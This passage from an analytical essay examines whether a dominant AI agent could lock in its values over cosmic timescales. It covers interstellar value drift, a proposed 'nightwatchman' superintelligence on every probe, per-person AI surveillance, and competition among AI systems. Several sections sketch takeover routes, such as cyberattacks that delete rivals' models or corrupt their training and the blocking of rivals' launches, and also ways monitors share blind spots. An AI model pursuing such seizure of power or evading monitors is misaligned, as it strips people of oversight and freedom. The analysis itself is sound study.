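An agent that wants more computing power than fits in such a space has to give up some unity, and heat makes the trade-off worse. Sandberg's later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* describes a sphere of computers that cools only by radiating from its surface. At full speed, one design would melt if its radius exceeded 470 metres. At 3% of full speed, it would give off a thousandth of the heat, so its radius could reach 470 kilometres. Slower steps give signals more time to travel, so each synchronised unit could be about 32 times as wide. But the whole sphere would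 be 1,000 times as wide, so it would contain about 30,000 times as many units that couldn't keep in step with one another.

Sandberg suggests that a mind could stay unified by working in layers. In the human brain, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower high-level ones step in when needed, yet the person experiences a single mind. A larger mind could have more layers, each slower than the one below.

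This might work for a planet, but it would give the top layer very little control over a galaxy. If the time a signal takes to cross the galaxy corresponded to a tenth of a second in a human brain, the top layer would need a million years for what a person thinks in one second. In a billion years, it would get through about 17 minutes of human thought. The lower layers would have to make nearly all the decisions, so they would need to share the top layer's goals.

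### Consulting a central interpreter

Finnveden and colleagues describe two ways to keep the parts of an institution faithful to its values. A central interpreter can decide what those values require, while the other parts try to do what the interpreter would want. Alternatively, each part can hold the values itself and act on its own judgement.

They expect an institution with complex values to prefer the central interpreter wherever signals are fast enough. Suppose a colony that has to protect conscious beings finds organisms floating in the clouds of a giant planet. The colony can ask the interpreter whether the organisms count as conscious. The interpreter can spend far more effort on the question than the colony could, and every colony can then follow the same ruling. If each colony decided for itself, their values might slowly drift apart and bring them into conflict.

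A central interpreter also makes supervision easier. A supervisor only has to check whether a colony has roughly accurate beliefs about what the interpreter would say, and whether it is motivated to act on them. The supervisor can test those beliefs against actual rulings, but has no such test for whether a colony shares a long and subtle set of values. The weakness is that everything depends on the interpreter, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling.

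Consultation works only if the answer arrives before the colony has to decide. If a decision can wait for a time *T*, the colony can be at most *cT*/2 from the interpreter, where *c* is the speed of light. For a decision that can wait a day, the limit is 13 billion kilometres, about three times as far as Neptune. For one that can wait ten years, it is five light-years, which just includes the nearest star. A colony on the far side of the galaxy would have to wait 200,000 years for an answer.

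The distance at which a central interpreter fails therefore depends on how soon a decision is needed. It would be too slow to direct a battle even on Mars, but it could rule on the cloud organisms for colonies around nearby stars if those colonies left the clouds alone for a few decades. Finnveden and colleagues think that solar systems a few light-years apart could stay in touch, but that the more distant parts of an institution that filled the Milky Way could not. The centre could still broadcast its rulings, but those reaching a colony 50,000 light-years away would be based on what the colony had reported 100,000 years earlier. Waiting would not help with the most distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe will eventually carry them beyond the reach of any signal.

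### Copies that act alone

A distant colony would need its own interpreter, such as the restarted judge described earlier, and everything else required to act without help, which would make it a full copy of the agent. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in could survive this arrangement. If every expedition has stable values, each colony can keep the original values without hearing from the others. Colonies that meet later may have developed different ways of pursuing the same goals, but they could settle their differences using a rule they have preserved perfectly since before they separated.

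Two colonies might meet after 100,000 years and find that one protects the cloud organisms as conscious beings while the other has been mining the clouds. The rule might require them to start a fresh copy of the original judge, present their evidence and accept its verdict. Both could confirm that the copy was genuine by comparing it with their own archives.

Such a rule should work well if both colonies still want the same thing. If one has come to value mining for its own sake, it has no reason to accept the verdict unless someone can force it to. It might also sincerely believe that it followed the rule and that the other colony briefed the judge unfairly.

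The arrangement therefore needs drift to be very rare, which is harder to achieve with many colonies. If each of 100 million colonies had a one-in-a-million chance of drifting over some period, about 100 of them would drift. That might not matter much if they stayed where they were, but they might spread faster than the rest.

### Why colonists might diverge

In Hanson's model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), "seeds" land at stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds, and whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it. Colonists fall behind if they spend resources on anything that doesn't help them travel. Eventually, the leading edge consists only of colonists who move at the highest average speed they can sustain, whatever the founders valued. For example, if one lineage travels 1% faster than the others, it will be 100 light-years ahead by the time they have covered 10,000, and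 it will reach every new star first.

Hanson's result assumes that the colonists' values vary or can mutate, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems. He presented these assumptions as reasonable, but not the only reasonable ones. In an April 1998 email about the model, he acknowledged that it wasn't clear how much such colonists would mutate. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete.

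Variation may also have sources other than copying errors. Carl Shulman's paper on "superorganisms" considered groups of brain emulations that would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Frequent resets to the same saved state would keep their values from drifting. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that parts of a large system that adapt to different local conditions may also change their values, and that finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. He added that there may be no easy way to combine in one mind what many specialised copies have learned.

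Hanson also pointed out that evolution and human organisations produce close agreement on values in small groups, such as firms, but much less in whole nations or species. Like his comparison with long-lived firms, this is weaker evidence about an agent that can copy and inspect its own parts. His point about adaptation is harder to answer, especially over long distances. Colonies around different stars will face different problems, and each will have to wait years to check what the others have learned.

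Some critics of the idea that a highly intelligent agent could keep any goal argue more broadly that a singleton is still subject to selection after it defeats its rivals. It has to notice new threats, repair itself and police its descendants, and intelligence helps with all three. An agent that wants paperclips also has to keep translating that goal into the terms of each better theory of the world, while an agent that values intelligence for its own sake doesn't. So either the singleton keeps growing in intelligence, or it stagnates and breaks up, and selection resumes among its parts. They compare it to the British Empire, which was very inventive at its height but then stagnated and dissolved, while its former parts went on competing.

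An agent that conquered the galaxy couldn't then stop thinking, but becoming more intelligent need not change its goal if it judges each upgrade by the goal it already has. The effort of translating the goal matters only if something else is competing for the same resources. Comparing the agent to an empire leaves out that an empire's provinces were full of people with their own aims. A stagnant agent made of faithful copies would respond badly to new dangers, but it is unclear which of its parts would want to leave.

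### What selection has to work on

Selection can change a population's values only if differences in values affect growth and pass from parent to offspring. In the simplest model, the average growth rate rises at a rate equal to the variance in inherited growth rates. A colony with rich asteroids may grow faster than others, but its daughter colonies may not find rich asteroids, so this advantage isn't inherited. If all colonies pass on the same values and methods, the inherited variance is zero and selection has no effect.

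The main reply to Hanson's model is that error correction would remove most copying mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues add that supervisors could notice if a bug began to replicate itself.

Even very rare variation could be a problem. Suppose one colony in a trillion acquires an inherited trait that lets its lineage grow 0.1 percentage points faster each year than the rest. Its descendants would make up half of all colonies after about 28,000 years if every colony had room to keep growing. In practice they would run out of room, because no colony can expand faster than light and most good sites would soon have owners. But the agent would still need a way to stop a successful variant.

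The agent could also make fewer generations of copies. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so evolutionary pressure can have a large effect over many generations, whereas long-range settlement needs only a few. Crossing the galaxy in steps of 10 light-years takes 10,000 generations. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of introducing an inherited change, about 1% of the colonies at the far end would carry one, compared with one in a million if probes flew there directly from home.

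Colonists who stay faithful to their makers' values need not be much slower than colonists who care only about speed. A probe already needs a factory, fuel and a large store of technical knowledge, and a record of those values would add very little. If the record slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be only 0.01 light-years behind after 10 billion light-years. Differences in the spacing of stars or collisions with dust would matter far more. The expansion of the universe also limits how far anyone can travel, so tiny differences in speed can't add up forever.

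These replies work better against copying errors than against changes caused by learning. Two colonies that start out identical will have different experiences, which may change their values. If each new probe carries a copy of its parent's current state, those changes can pass to daughter colonies. The agent could instead require every probe to carry the founding version and receive local knowledge separately. That would stop drifted values from passing directly to the next generation, but each new colony would have to relearn any skill its parent couldn't write down.

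### How bodies suppress rebellious cells

Animals face a similar problem on a much smaller scale. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, and a mutation that makes one cell divide faster can help that cell's descendants at the body's expense. *Cancer across the tree of life* describes cancer as a breakdown of cooperation in which some cells "cheat". Complex multicellular life has evolved independently at least seven times, so ways of suppressing cheating cells must have evolved repeatedly too.

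*Principles of cooperation across systems* lists five kinds of cooperation on which cancer cells cheat. Healthy cells limit their own division, die when they should, split up the body's work, share resources and maintain their environment. A dominant agent could similarly restrict probe launches, reset its workers, keep shipbuilding away from most colonies, set energy budgets and protect shared networks.

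According to Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It*, cells also detect and suppress other cells that cheat, and scientists can look for cells that consume resources too quickly or damage their surroundings. An agent could watch for the same signs in a colony without reading its thoughts.

The comparison fails in some important ways. Digital copying can be far more accurate than cell division, so an agent should have fewer rebels to deal with. But immune cells can reach most of the body quickly, whereas help from the other side of the galaxy would take at least 100,000 years to arrive. A tumour usually dies with its host, but a rebel colony could survive on its own and plan how to avoid detection.

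Bodies also have good defences because natural selection removed many bodies with worse ones. When cancer kills an animal, its relatives live on. A dominant agent has no population of similar agents from which better defences could evolve, and nothing with the same values would replace it if its defences failed. It would have to design its defences in advance and make them last much longer than any body.

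### A guardian in every colony

Distance gives an interstellar agent a strong reason to keep its defences close to the parts that might rebel, as a body does with its cells. In an email exchange in March 1998, Hanson noted that if some colonists slipped ahead of the permitted frontier, the effort needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai agreed that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area.

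Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting an enforcer on every spacecraft. The name comes from Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects property, enforces contracts and defends its people. A supplement to *AI 2040* had already mentioned the idea in passing. *AI 2040* is a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were thinking about a very similar idea in 2022.

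Forethought argues that punishment from a distance would fail. If one civilisation conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than spend resources on a war. Some harms also have to be stopped before they happen. A colony might join a wasteful race for resources or create enormous suffering. If physics allows it, a colony might trigger a collapse of empty space that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Even if each colony were very unlikely to do any of this, with enough colonies, one eventually would.

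The proposal works as follows:

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman. People first take time to choose its design and rules, even if this delays expansion.
2. The nightwatchman stays powerful enough that nobody in the new colony can defeat it. This may require it to monitor heavy industry and any new superintelligence.
3. It stops any outgoing probe that lacks a copy of the nightwatchman or breaks the rules against racing.
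4. It checks how colonists use computers and other resources, and prevents whatever the code forbids. Otherwise the colonists govern themselves.
5. It can also enforce contracts between star systems if the parties ask it to, and perhaps collect taxes for public goods.

Enforcing contracts would make long-distance trade safer. If the Andromeda galaxy broke a promise to Earth, Earth might keep honoring the deal for two million years before finding out. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could enforce the promise from the first day.

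The nightwatchmen would form a singleton but not a dominant agent, because they would enforce a short code among people with many different values. A dominant agent could police its own colonies the same way, with a longer code.

#### Updates and expiry

The nightwatchmen would accept updates from legitimate authorities. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, every nightwatchman would add it to the code. If someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, the nightwatchmen would learn to watch for it.

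A vote across the galaxy could take 200,000 years to collect and announce, and different star systems would enforce different codes while the result spread. A warning about the collapse of empty space would travel no faster than the collapse itself, so it would help only if nobody had already triggered a collapse.

Attackers could also send false updates. A nightwatchman would have to decide whether an order really came from an authority it had last heard from thousands of years before, and whether that authority was still legitimate. If two authorities sent contradictory orders, the nightwatchman would need a rule for choosing between them. Forethought recognises that rogue actors can change a code that is too easy to update, while one that is too hard to update could block moral progress.

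The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off after colonists had settled every reachable star system and, ideally, after the galaxies had drifted out of contact, so that a disaster in one could no longer reach the others. Forethought thinks most lives might come after this point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But colonies in the same galaxy could still reach one another, and nobody would remain to stop a colony from creating suffering.

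#### Identical or varied guardians

If every nightwatchman is identical, one bug could affect all of them, and they are designed to be too strong for the colonists to resist. Using many different designs limits the damage from any one bug but makes it more likely that at least one design is flawed. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every colony has a flawed nightwatchman. With 100 designs, each used in 1% of the colonies, there is a 63% chance that some colonies have one.

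The better arrangement depends on how much damage a failed nightwatchman causes. If a flawed nightwatchman harms only its own colony, the expected loss is 1% of colonies under either arrangement, and variety makes losing them all almost impossible. If a single badly guarded colony would destroy the universe, variety raises the chance of total loss from 1% to 63%.

A possible compromise is to put superintelligences of the same three designs in every colony and have them decide by majority vote, just as a computer can store three copies of a bit and use the majority value. But the designs might share flaws, and three superintelligences with power over a colony might conspire against it.

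#### Keeping to a narrow code

Whatever their design, the nightwatchmen would need extensive surveillance powers. They would have to detect attempts to build superweapons, launch unauthorised spacecraft or disable the nightwatchmen themselves. Forethought thinks this might mean monitoring every large industrial facility. The same powers would let the nightwatchmen enforce much more than the code. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that they would enforce only the narrow code.

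A short code should be easier to preserve than everything a civilisation values. A rule about which probes may leave needs little interpretation, but a ban on astronomical suffering needs much more, because a nightwatchman would have to decide which of the unfamiliar minds in its colony could suffer. In a distant part of the galaxy, it couldn't wait for a ruling from home.

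## Stopping rebellion, decay and disaster

A guardian in every colony would protect the agent against its own distant parts. The agent would also have to survive rebellion by the people living under it, the decay of its own institutions and natural disasters. The longest-lived empires lasted about 2,000 years, so anyone who thinks a dominant agent could last for millions of years has to explain why it would survive what ended those empires.

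### Why earlier regimes fell

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant agent served by loyal AI could avoid four causes of past instability: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new technology, and revolt from within.

Foreign powers can end a regime by force. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years, and Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Japan almost completely gave up guns while isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Almost by definition, a dominant agent would face no foreign powers unless it met aliens. It is harder to say whether any agent could become dominant. Nobody has governed the whole world, but this has been technologically possible for only a short time, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that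 it can't happen.

In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession decides how long a totalitarian regime lasts. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving toward a market economy after Mao died. A regime could try to raise true believers by shielding future leaders from the outside world, but it would then fall behind its rivals. If it doesn't shield them, they may lose faith, as Caplan thinks Soviet party members did when they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. He therefore sees great danger in technology that solves the problem of succession and in movement toward world government. A dominant agent would combine these two dangers.

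On Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He admitted that this involved guesswork.

Caplan also thinks that if Stalin's life-extension programme had made him immortal, there would be an 80% chance that he would still have been ruling Russia in 2018. Sandberg disagreed in a podcast by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. He had used databases of political leaders to fit a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age changes the risk of losing power at each moment. Removing the effect of ageing lengthened authoritarian leaders' average rule of about twelve years by only four. Few dictators die peacefully at home, and most are brought down by the people around them.

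These two estimates imply annual risks that differ by a factor of about 18. If the risk is constant, an average rule of 16 years means a risk of about 6% a year, which would give a ruler less than a 2% chance of lasting from 1953, when Stalin died, to 2018. Caplan's 80% requires a risk of about 0.3% a year. Stalin may well have been safer than average, since Sandberg also found that the risk is highest for new dictators and falls once they have got rid of their competitors. A rare ruler who secures complete control could also face a much lower risk than average, and a lock-in needs only one such ruler. But even Caplan's figure would give an immortal Stalin only about a 3% chance of ruling for a thousand years.

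If insiders are the main danger, a ruler gains more by replacing them than by not ageing. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsiders interfered. Copies of a person can conflict with each other, so the example works better with AI systems that share a goal.

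Some revolts succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside, and others succeed even though the state's supporters fight back. Finnveden and colleagues think that replacing human soldiers and officials with aligned AI would prevent the first kind, and that a large enough advantage in power would prevent the second. The first claim depends on the AI staying loyal, which is why resets and loyalty tests matter. Human plotters have to recruit officers one at a time, and any of them may inform on the others. Automation would make coups rarer, but if every soldier were a copy of the same system, a single flaw could turn the whole army against the state at once, with no recruiting to give it away.

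New technology has changed values by favouring some groups over others. Farming brought larger groups of people together, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change should disappear at technological maturity. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could stop mattering much earlier, because an invention can only change which group prevails if the groups are roughly similar in strength. If an agent controlled 99.9% of the world's factories and computers, an invention that made everyone else ten times as productive would still leave them with about 1% of total output. A cheap weapon that could destroy the whole world would be an exception, since its owner wouldn't need comparable strength.

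### How long empires, states and firms last

An institution's *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that it ends, given that it has lasted so far. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found that this rate didn't depend on an empire's age, based on 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE that lasted about 220 years on average. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires and found the same pattern, with an average life of 298 years and a median of 210.

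An average lifespan of 298 years implies a risk of collapse of about 0.34% a year. At that rate, an empire has a 3.5% chance of lasting a thousand years and virtually no chance of lasting a million. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be nearly 5,000 times lower. Ciliberti also tracked each empire's size over time by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically stayed at their maximum size until they collapsed, so an empire that shows no visible decline may still be at risk.

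Other data suggest that states do age. Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied 324 premodern states with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death. The risk of a state ending rose for about two centuries and then stayed high, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). The archaeologist Tim Kohler adds, in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, that droughts and catastrophes are often only triggers, whose effect depends on conditions inside a society. These results may differ from Ciliberti's because of the choice of cases, or because a sample was too small to show a moderate rise in the early risk. States did not become safer with age in either set of data.

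Individual reigns and companies end much faster. *Here today, gone tomorrow?* (Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg) reports that Chinese emperors lost their thrones at a constant rate from 221 BCE to 1911, and that half of all reigns ended within 10 years. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. The companies' half-life was also about a decade, whatever their age or industry.

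None of these groups is a fair reference class for a dominant agent. Companies compete with one another, and many disappear because another company buys them. Emperors were mortal and depended on courtiers and generals. Empires are the closest match in scale, but unlike a dominant agent, they have neighbours competing for the same resources. Ciliberti suggests that this constant competition is why older empires are no safer than younger ones.

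The data also record when states ended rather than when their values changed. Ciliberti's source counts the Roman and Byzantine empires as one but treats every Chinese dynasty as separate, although a new dynasty could keep much of the old system of government. Scheffer and colleagues count the arrival of a new ruling elite as an ending, even if daily life hardly changed. With a dominant agent, the opposite mistake of missing a change in values is more likely, since its values could drift while its name, borders and machines stayed the same.

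*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates states in the Old World, and its results give a reason not to dismiss the historical record entirely. About 30% of the simulated states collapse from within, and growing neighbours annex the rest. But all the largest empires collapse from within, because few rivals are big enough to invade them. A state without foreign enemies can therefore still collapse, and in this model the cause is an elite that outgrows the opportunities available to it. A dominant agent could avoid that by deciding how many copies to make and building them not to compete for status. We cannot determine from data on farming empires whether a society of machines would have some other internal weakness.

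### A watcher for every person

If loyal machines do all the essential work, people can't bring the agent down by going on strike. They would have to do something actively harmful, which the agent can watch for. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case where a separate human-level AI watches each person at all times. Under their assumptions, this would work at least as well as having a loyal human follow each person around.

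In 2022, renting eight A100 chips, which companies use to run AI, cost about $10 an hour. Together they could perform between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations per second, which probably matches or exceeds a human brain. Running eight billion AI watchers for a year (8,760 hours), each on eight chips, would have cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. There were only enough chips to run a few million AI systems of that size. The table shows how the total cost changes with the hourly price.

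| Price of a watcher per hour | Yearly cost for 8 billion people | Share of world output in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $700 trillion | 700% |
| $1 | $70 trillion | 70% |
| 10 cents | $7 trillion | 7% |
| 1 cent | $700 billion | 0.7% |

The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If it fell at those rates after 2022, a watcher would cost $1 to $5 an hour in 2026, and watching everyone would cost $70 trillion to $340 trillion a year, which is still far too expensive. The price of a watcher would reach one cent an hour in about 2034 at the faster rate, or about 2061 at the slower one.

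These projections cover only hardware. A more efficient program could do the same watching with fewer operations, and Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI both to speed up technical progress and to make the world much richer. The agent could also save money by having a simple program screen everyone and running a full watcher only when something looks suspicious. If the full watcher ran for 1% of each person's hours, it would cost $7 trillion even at the 2022 price, plus the cost of the screening. The cost of surveillance therefore looks like a temporary obstacle for a dominant agent.

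Watchers would sometimes make mistakes, but a serious plot takes many steps. Suppose a plot needs 20 suspicious actions and a watcher has a 50% chance of noticing each one. If these chances are independent, only about one plot in a million goes unnoticed. With 8,000 plots a year, that would happen about once every 130 years. The unnoticed plot might still fail, and the agent could learn from each plot it caught. But if every watcher shares a blind spot, a plotter who finds it can take all 20 steps unnoticed and tell others how to do the same.

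Watching other AI systems is harder than watching people, because a watcher may not understand what a much more capable system is doing or why. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the agent might have to keep its own AI at least as capable as any other, possibly by banning anything better. Watching also takes more computing power as the watched systems grow. If independent AI systems used 10% of all computing power, giving each a watcher of equal size would take another 10%.

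### Controlling only weapons and spaceflight

Finnveden and colleagues think an agent would probably need much less surveillance than this, though they call this part of their argument more speculative. They identify two things it would have to control.

The first is military power. A group could try to build defences strong enough to resist the agent, but the factories and armies it would need would be easy to notice. It could instead try to destroy the agent, but the agent can keep copies of everything important all over the world, so the attack would have to cause destruction nearly everywhere. If weapons capable of this were easy to make, preventing such an attack could still require extensive surveillance. However, any civilisation that wanted to survive would face the same problem, so lock-in wouldn't create this need for surveillance.

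The second is departure into space. Anyone who escaped could build an independent civilisation strong enough to challenge the agent. This danger would end once the agent held all the resources within reach, because a fugitive would have nowhere to go. Until then, the agent would need to inspect launches, which are fewer and easier to spot than private conversations.

Human dictatorships also try to control ideas, because their soldiers and officials might be persuaded by them. An agent with reliable machine supporters would have little reason to care what people thought. It could allow free speech and even let people change many of its policies by voting. Finnveden and colleagues mention two possible exceptions. The agent would want to stop people from spreading any arguments that might make its own AI systems drift. It might also rely on an older kind of AI because that kind had more stable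 goals, and would then have to stop anyone from developing a better one.

The case for light control is persuasive for bombs and rockets, because inspectors can track the materials and equipment needed to build them. It is much weaker for cyberattack, which Finnveden and colleagues name as their main uncertainty. They worry that a hack might cause worldwide damage in a highly centralised world that it would not cause in a decentralised one. If every site runs the same program, an attacker might use one flaw in it to disable all the sites together, whereas physical weapons would have to reach each one. The attacker could also prepare on an ordinary computer, without a factory that inspectors could detect.

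The agent could defend itself well against cyberattacks by using separately written programs at different sites, disconnecting its archives from every network, and using its far greater computing power to find flaws before anyone else did. But it has to send orders and updates to its machines, and an attacker might get in through any channel it uses. An attacker also needs only one serious flaw that the agent has missed. A cyberattack therefore seems the most plausible way for a weak group to defeat a dominant agent. If the agent responded by watching everyone who could write software, it would lose much of the saving from light control.

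### Populations that support their ruler

An agent could also remove the wish to rebel. MacAskill expects that after AGI most new beings will be AI systems, whose designers can choose their preferences. With advanced enough technology, parents or governments might choose the preferences of human children too. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship are much more likely to support their ruler sincerely, because someone designed them to, than to hate the ruler secretly, as people usually imagine. A ruler who knew for certain that nobody would ever rebel would not need to watch anyone.

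That certainty would be hard to get. The designed citizens would learn from experience, so their loyalty could drift for the same reasons as the agent's own goals. If each of a trillion citizens had a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming disloyal in a given year, about a thousand would do so every year. The disloyal citizens would have trouble finding allies, since almost everyone around them would gladly report them. This might make a designed population very stable even if its design were imperfect, but the agent would still want to guard its most dangerous weapons.

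The method also takes time to work on an existing population. The agent would have to wait for people to die, persuade them to use new technology to change their own minds, or use force. Some people might volunteer for the change. MacAskill suggests a religious zealot could choose unshakeable faith, or a party member could choose permanent loyalty to prove devotion to the cause. Social pressure could then push more moderate people to do the same.

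Designed values could also become fixed without a dictator. MacAskill notes that science may progress partly because older scientists die and younger ones are more open to new ideas, and that moral progress may work the same way. Moral views could therefore last if each generation can make sure that the next one shares them.

### Natural disasters

Ord estimated the risk that natural disasters will destroy humanity, or cause a collapse from which it never recovers, at about 1 in 10,000 this century. At that rate, there is a 63% chance of at least one such disaster in a million years, so an agent as fragile as present-day humanity would probably not last that long. But the main natural dangers to humans are much less serious for machines. Machines can't catch the diseases that cause pandemics. Asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mostly by filling the sky with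 dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy for the few years it took the sky to clear.

An asteroid much larger than the one that killed the dinosaurs could melt the Earth's surface, but none that large has struck in the last 100 million years, and an advanced civilisation could probably deflect one. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in 1 to 2 billion years and is likely to swallow the planet in 7 to 8 billion. An agent would have to move to other solar systems before then, and would have plenty of time to do so. Natural disasters therefore seem a minor threat compared with rebellion or a flaw in the agent's own software.

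### Decay without rivals

Hanson thinks a world government might fail without any enemy or disaster. In his Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*, he asks why some systems keep improving while others decay. His best example is large software systems. Programmers keep adding features and adapting the software to new machines, usually haphazardly. Parts that once worked separately come to depend on one another, so each change requires more changes elsewhere. Eventually, the system becomes so expensive to change that its owners throw it away and write a new one.

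Hanson sees a similar pattern in law. Legal systems grow more complex and harder to change, although a ruler can sometimes simplify them, as Emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Industries with many different firms keep innovating, but innovation drops sharply when a few firms dominate or when regulators in every country impose the same strict rules. Life has kept spreading and improving for billions of years, even though individual organisms age and die. In all these cases, new systems replace old ones. A world government would have no successor to replace it, so its decay could continue until everything depended on a system that nobody could repair.

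This argument also applies to a dominant agent, because its rules and procedures could become tangled even if its values were copied perfectly. Suppose the agent runs its economy with 1,000 programs, each of which depends on two others. Changing one program then requires only a few checks. If each program comes to depend on 200 others, the same change may require hundreds of checks, and each correction may cause further problems. The agent might then respond well to familiar events but be too slow to deal with a new kind of attack.

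But an institution can perform worse over time without losing power. Hanson cites evidence that old firms grow more slowly but do not die at a higher rate. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he concedes that a world government with no outside threats could more easily preserve itself, even if it was harmful. He also expects such a government to overreach and promise more than it can deliver. That would cause less trouble for a government that depends on loyal machines than for one that depends on public support.

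The agent could also use methods that work elsewhere, such as keeping its parts simple and separate, which Hanson raises as a possible remedy, or completely replacing an old system after long testing. Most of the pressure to change software comes from new hardware and new demands, which should both become rarer after technological maturity.

Replacing systems often gives the agent's values more chances to change, because each new system has to interpret them correctly. An agent that never replaced anything would avoid this risk but might become too rigid to survive an emergency. An agent could reduce both risks by replacing its factories and transport systems often while leaving its core values unchanged, provided it could keep the two separate.

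Hanson's more recent view gives less hope that decay would end a bad lock-in. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he writes that a world government of any existing type probably wouldn't last long, because such governments become less competent as they grow. He worries more about futarchy, his own proposal that people choose goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. A world futarchy aimed at preserving itself and pleasing its residents might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, while the population slowly shrank toward extinction. A dominant agent would presumably be at least as competent as a futarchy, so past failures of government are weak evidence that it would fall apart.

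## What happens to values when many agents compete

A dominant agent may never arise. Power could instead stay divided in a *decentralised ecology*, where many agents with separate goals trade and compete, and none can overrule the rest. The agents might be a handful of powerful AI systems or trillions of small ones. No single ruler would lock in values, but the agents that grew fastest might gradually replace the others, and their values would then prevail.

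### What keeps power divided

To take control, the first highly capable AI system would need a lead over its rivals and enough time to turn that lead into power. In the usual account, the lead widens through recursive self-improvement, in which each system designs a better successor. Whether this works depends on how long the lead is compared with the time capability takes to double. If the leader is *L* months ahead and everyone's capability doubles every *D* months, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the runner-up. A three-month lead makes it 8 times as capable if capability doubles every month, but only 1.2 times as capable if it doubles every year. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the leader's relative advantage shrinks.

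Doublings may be slow, because developers have typically needed months to train a new model, and chips and power stations take months or years to build. Language models also follow a power law, so each further improvement of the same size takes more resources than the last. But this is how AI has progressed with people running the research. A system that learned new skills without retraining, or found much better algorithms, might improve far faster.

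The leader would also need a quick way to turn ability into control. Elections come only every few years, and cornering the market for chips would probably take more than a few months. A cyberattack that deleted rivals' models or planted small errors in their training code could be faster. But in a close race, the rivals would be almost as capable and could defend themselves with their own AI systems.

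Even without a decisive attack, the leader might pull ahead gradually, because more resources bring more growth. This happens in strategy games such as *Civilization*, where an empire with more land can support more soldiers, who take more land. When people play against each other, though, the weaker players usually anticipate this and join forces. Suppose the leader holds 30% of all military power and four rivals hold 17.5% each. The leader could defeat any one of them but not two together. If its power grew one percentage point a year faster than theirs, it would need about 85 years to exceed their combined power, and they could attack at any time before then. If it grew 100 points faster, it would need only about ten months.

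Coalitions may matter more among AI systems than they did among empires. An agent made of loyal copies would mostly avoid the internal conflicts that stop human organisations from growing, so outside resistance might be the main limit on its growth.

A single winner looks most likely if the leader is several doublings ahead, finds an attack that nobody can counter in time, or grows too fast for a coalition to form. The leader could also win by controlling spaceflight. An agent that captured most of the Sun's energy and blocked its rivals' launches would eventually own nearly everything within reach, even if the rivals survived on Earth. But it might have to keep up the blockade for thousands or millions of years, until its colonies in distant galaxies could defend themselves.

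Some safety measures make divided power more likely. Defences that stop a badly designed AI system from seizing control would also stop a well-designed one from removing dangerous competitors. Whether that is good depends on how bad prolonged competition would be.

### Changes that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition leads the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away or take up farming, or they died. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably have rejected the change if they had been given the choice.

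Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no generation really chooses the future while competitive pressure or random drift is strong. He thinks new technology and economic life largely caused the changes in values that came with farming. If so, competition can affect values indirectly. It can favour a way of living, and the people who live that way may come to approve of it.

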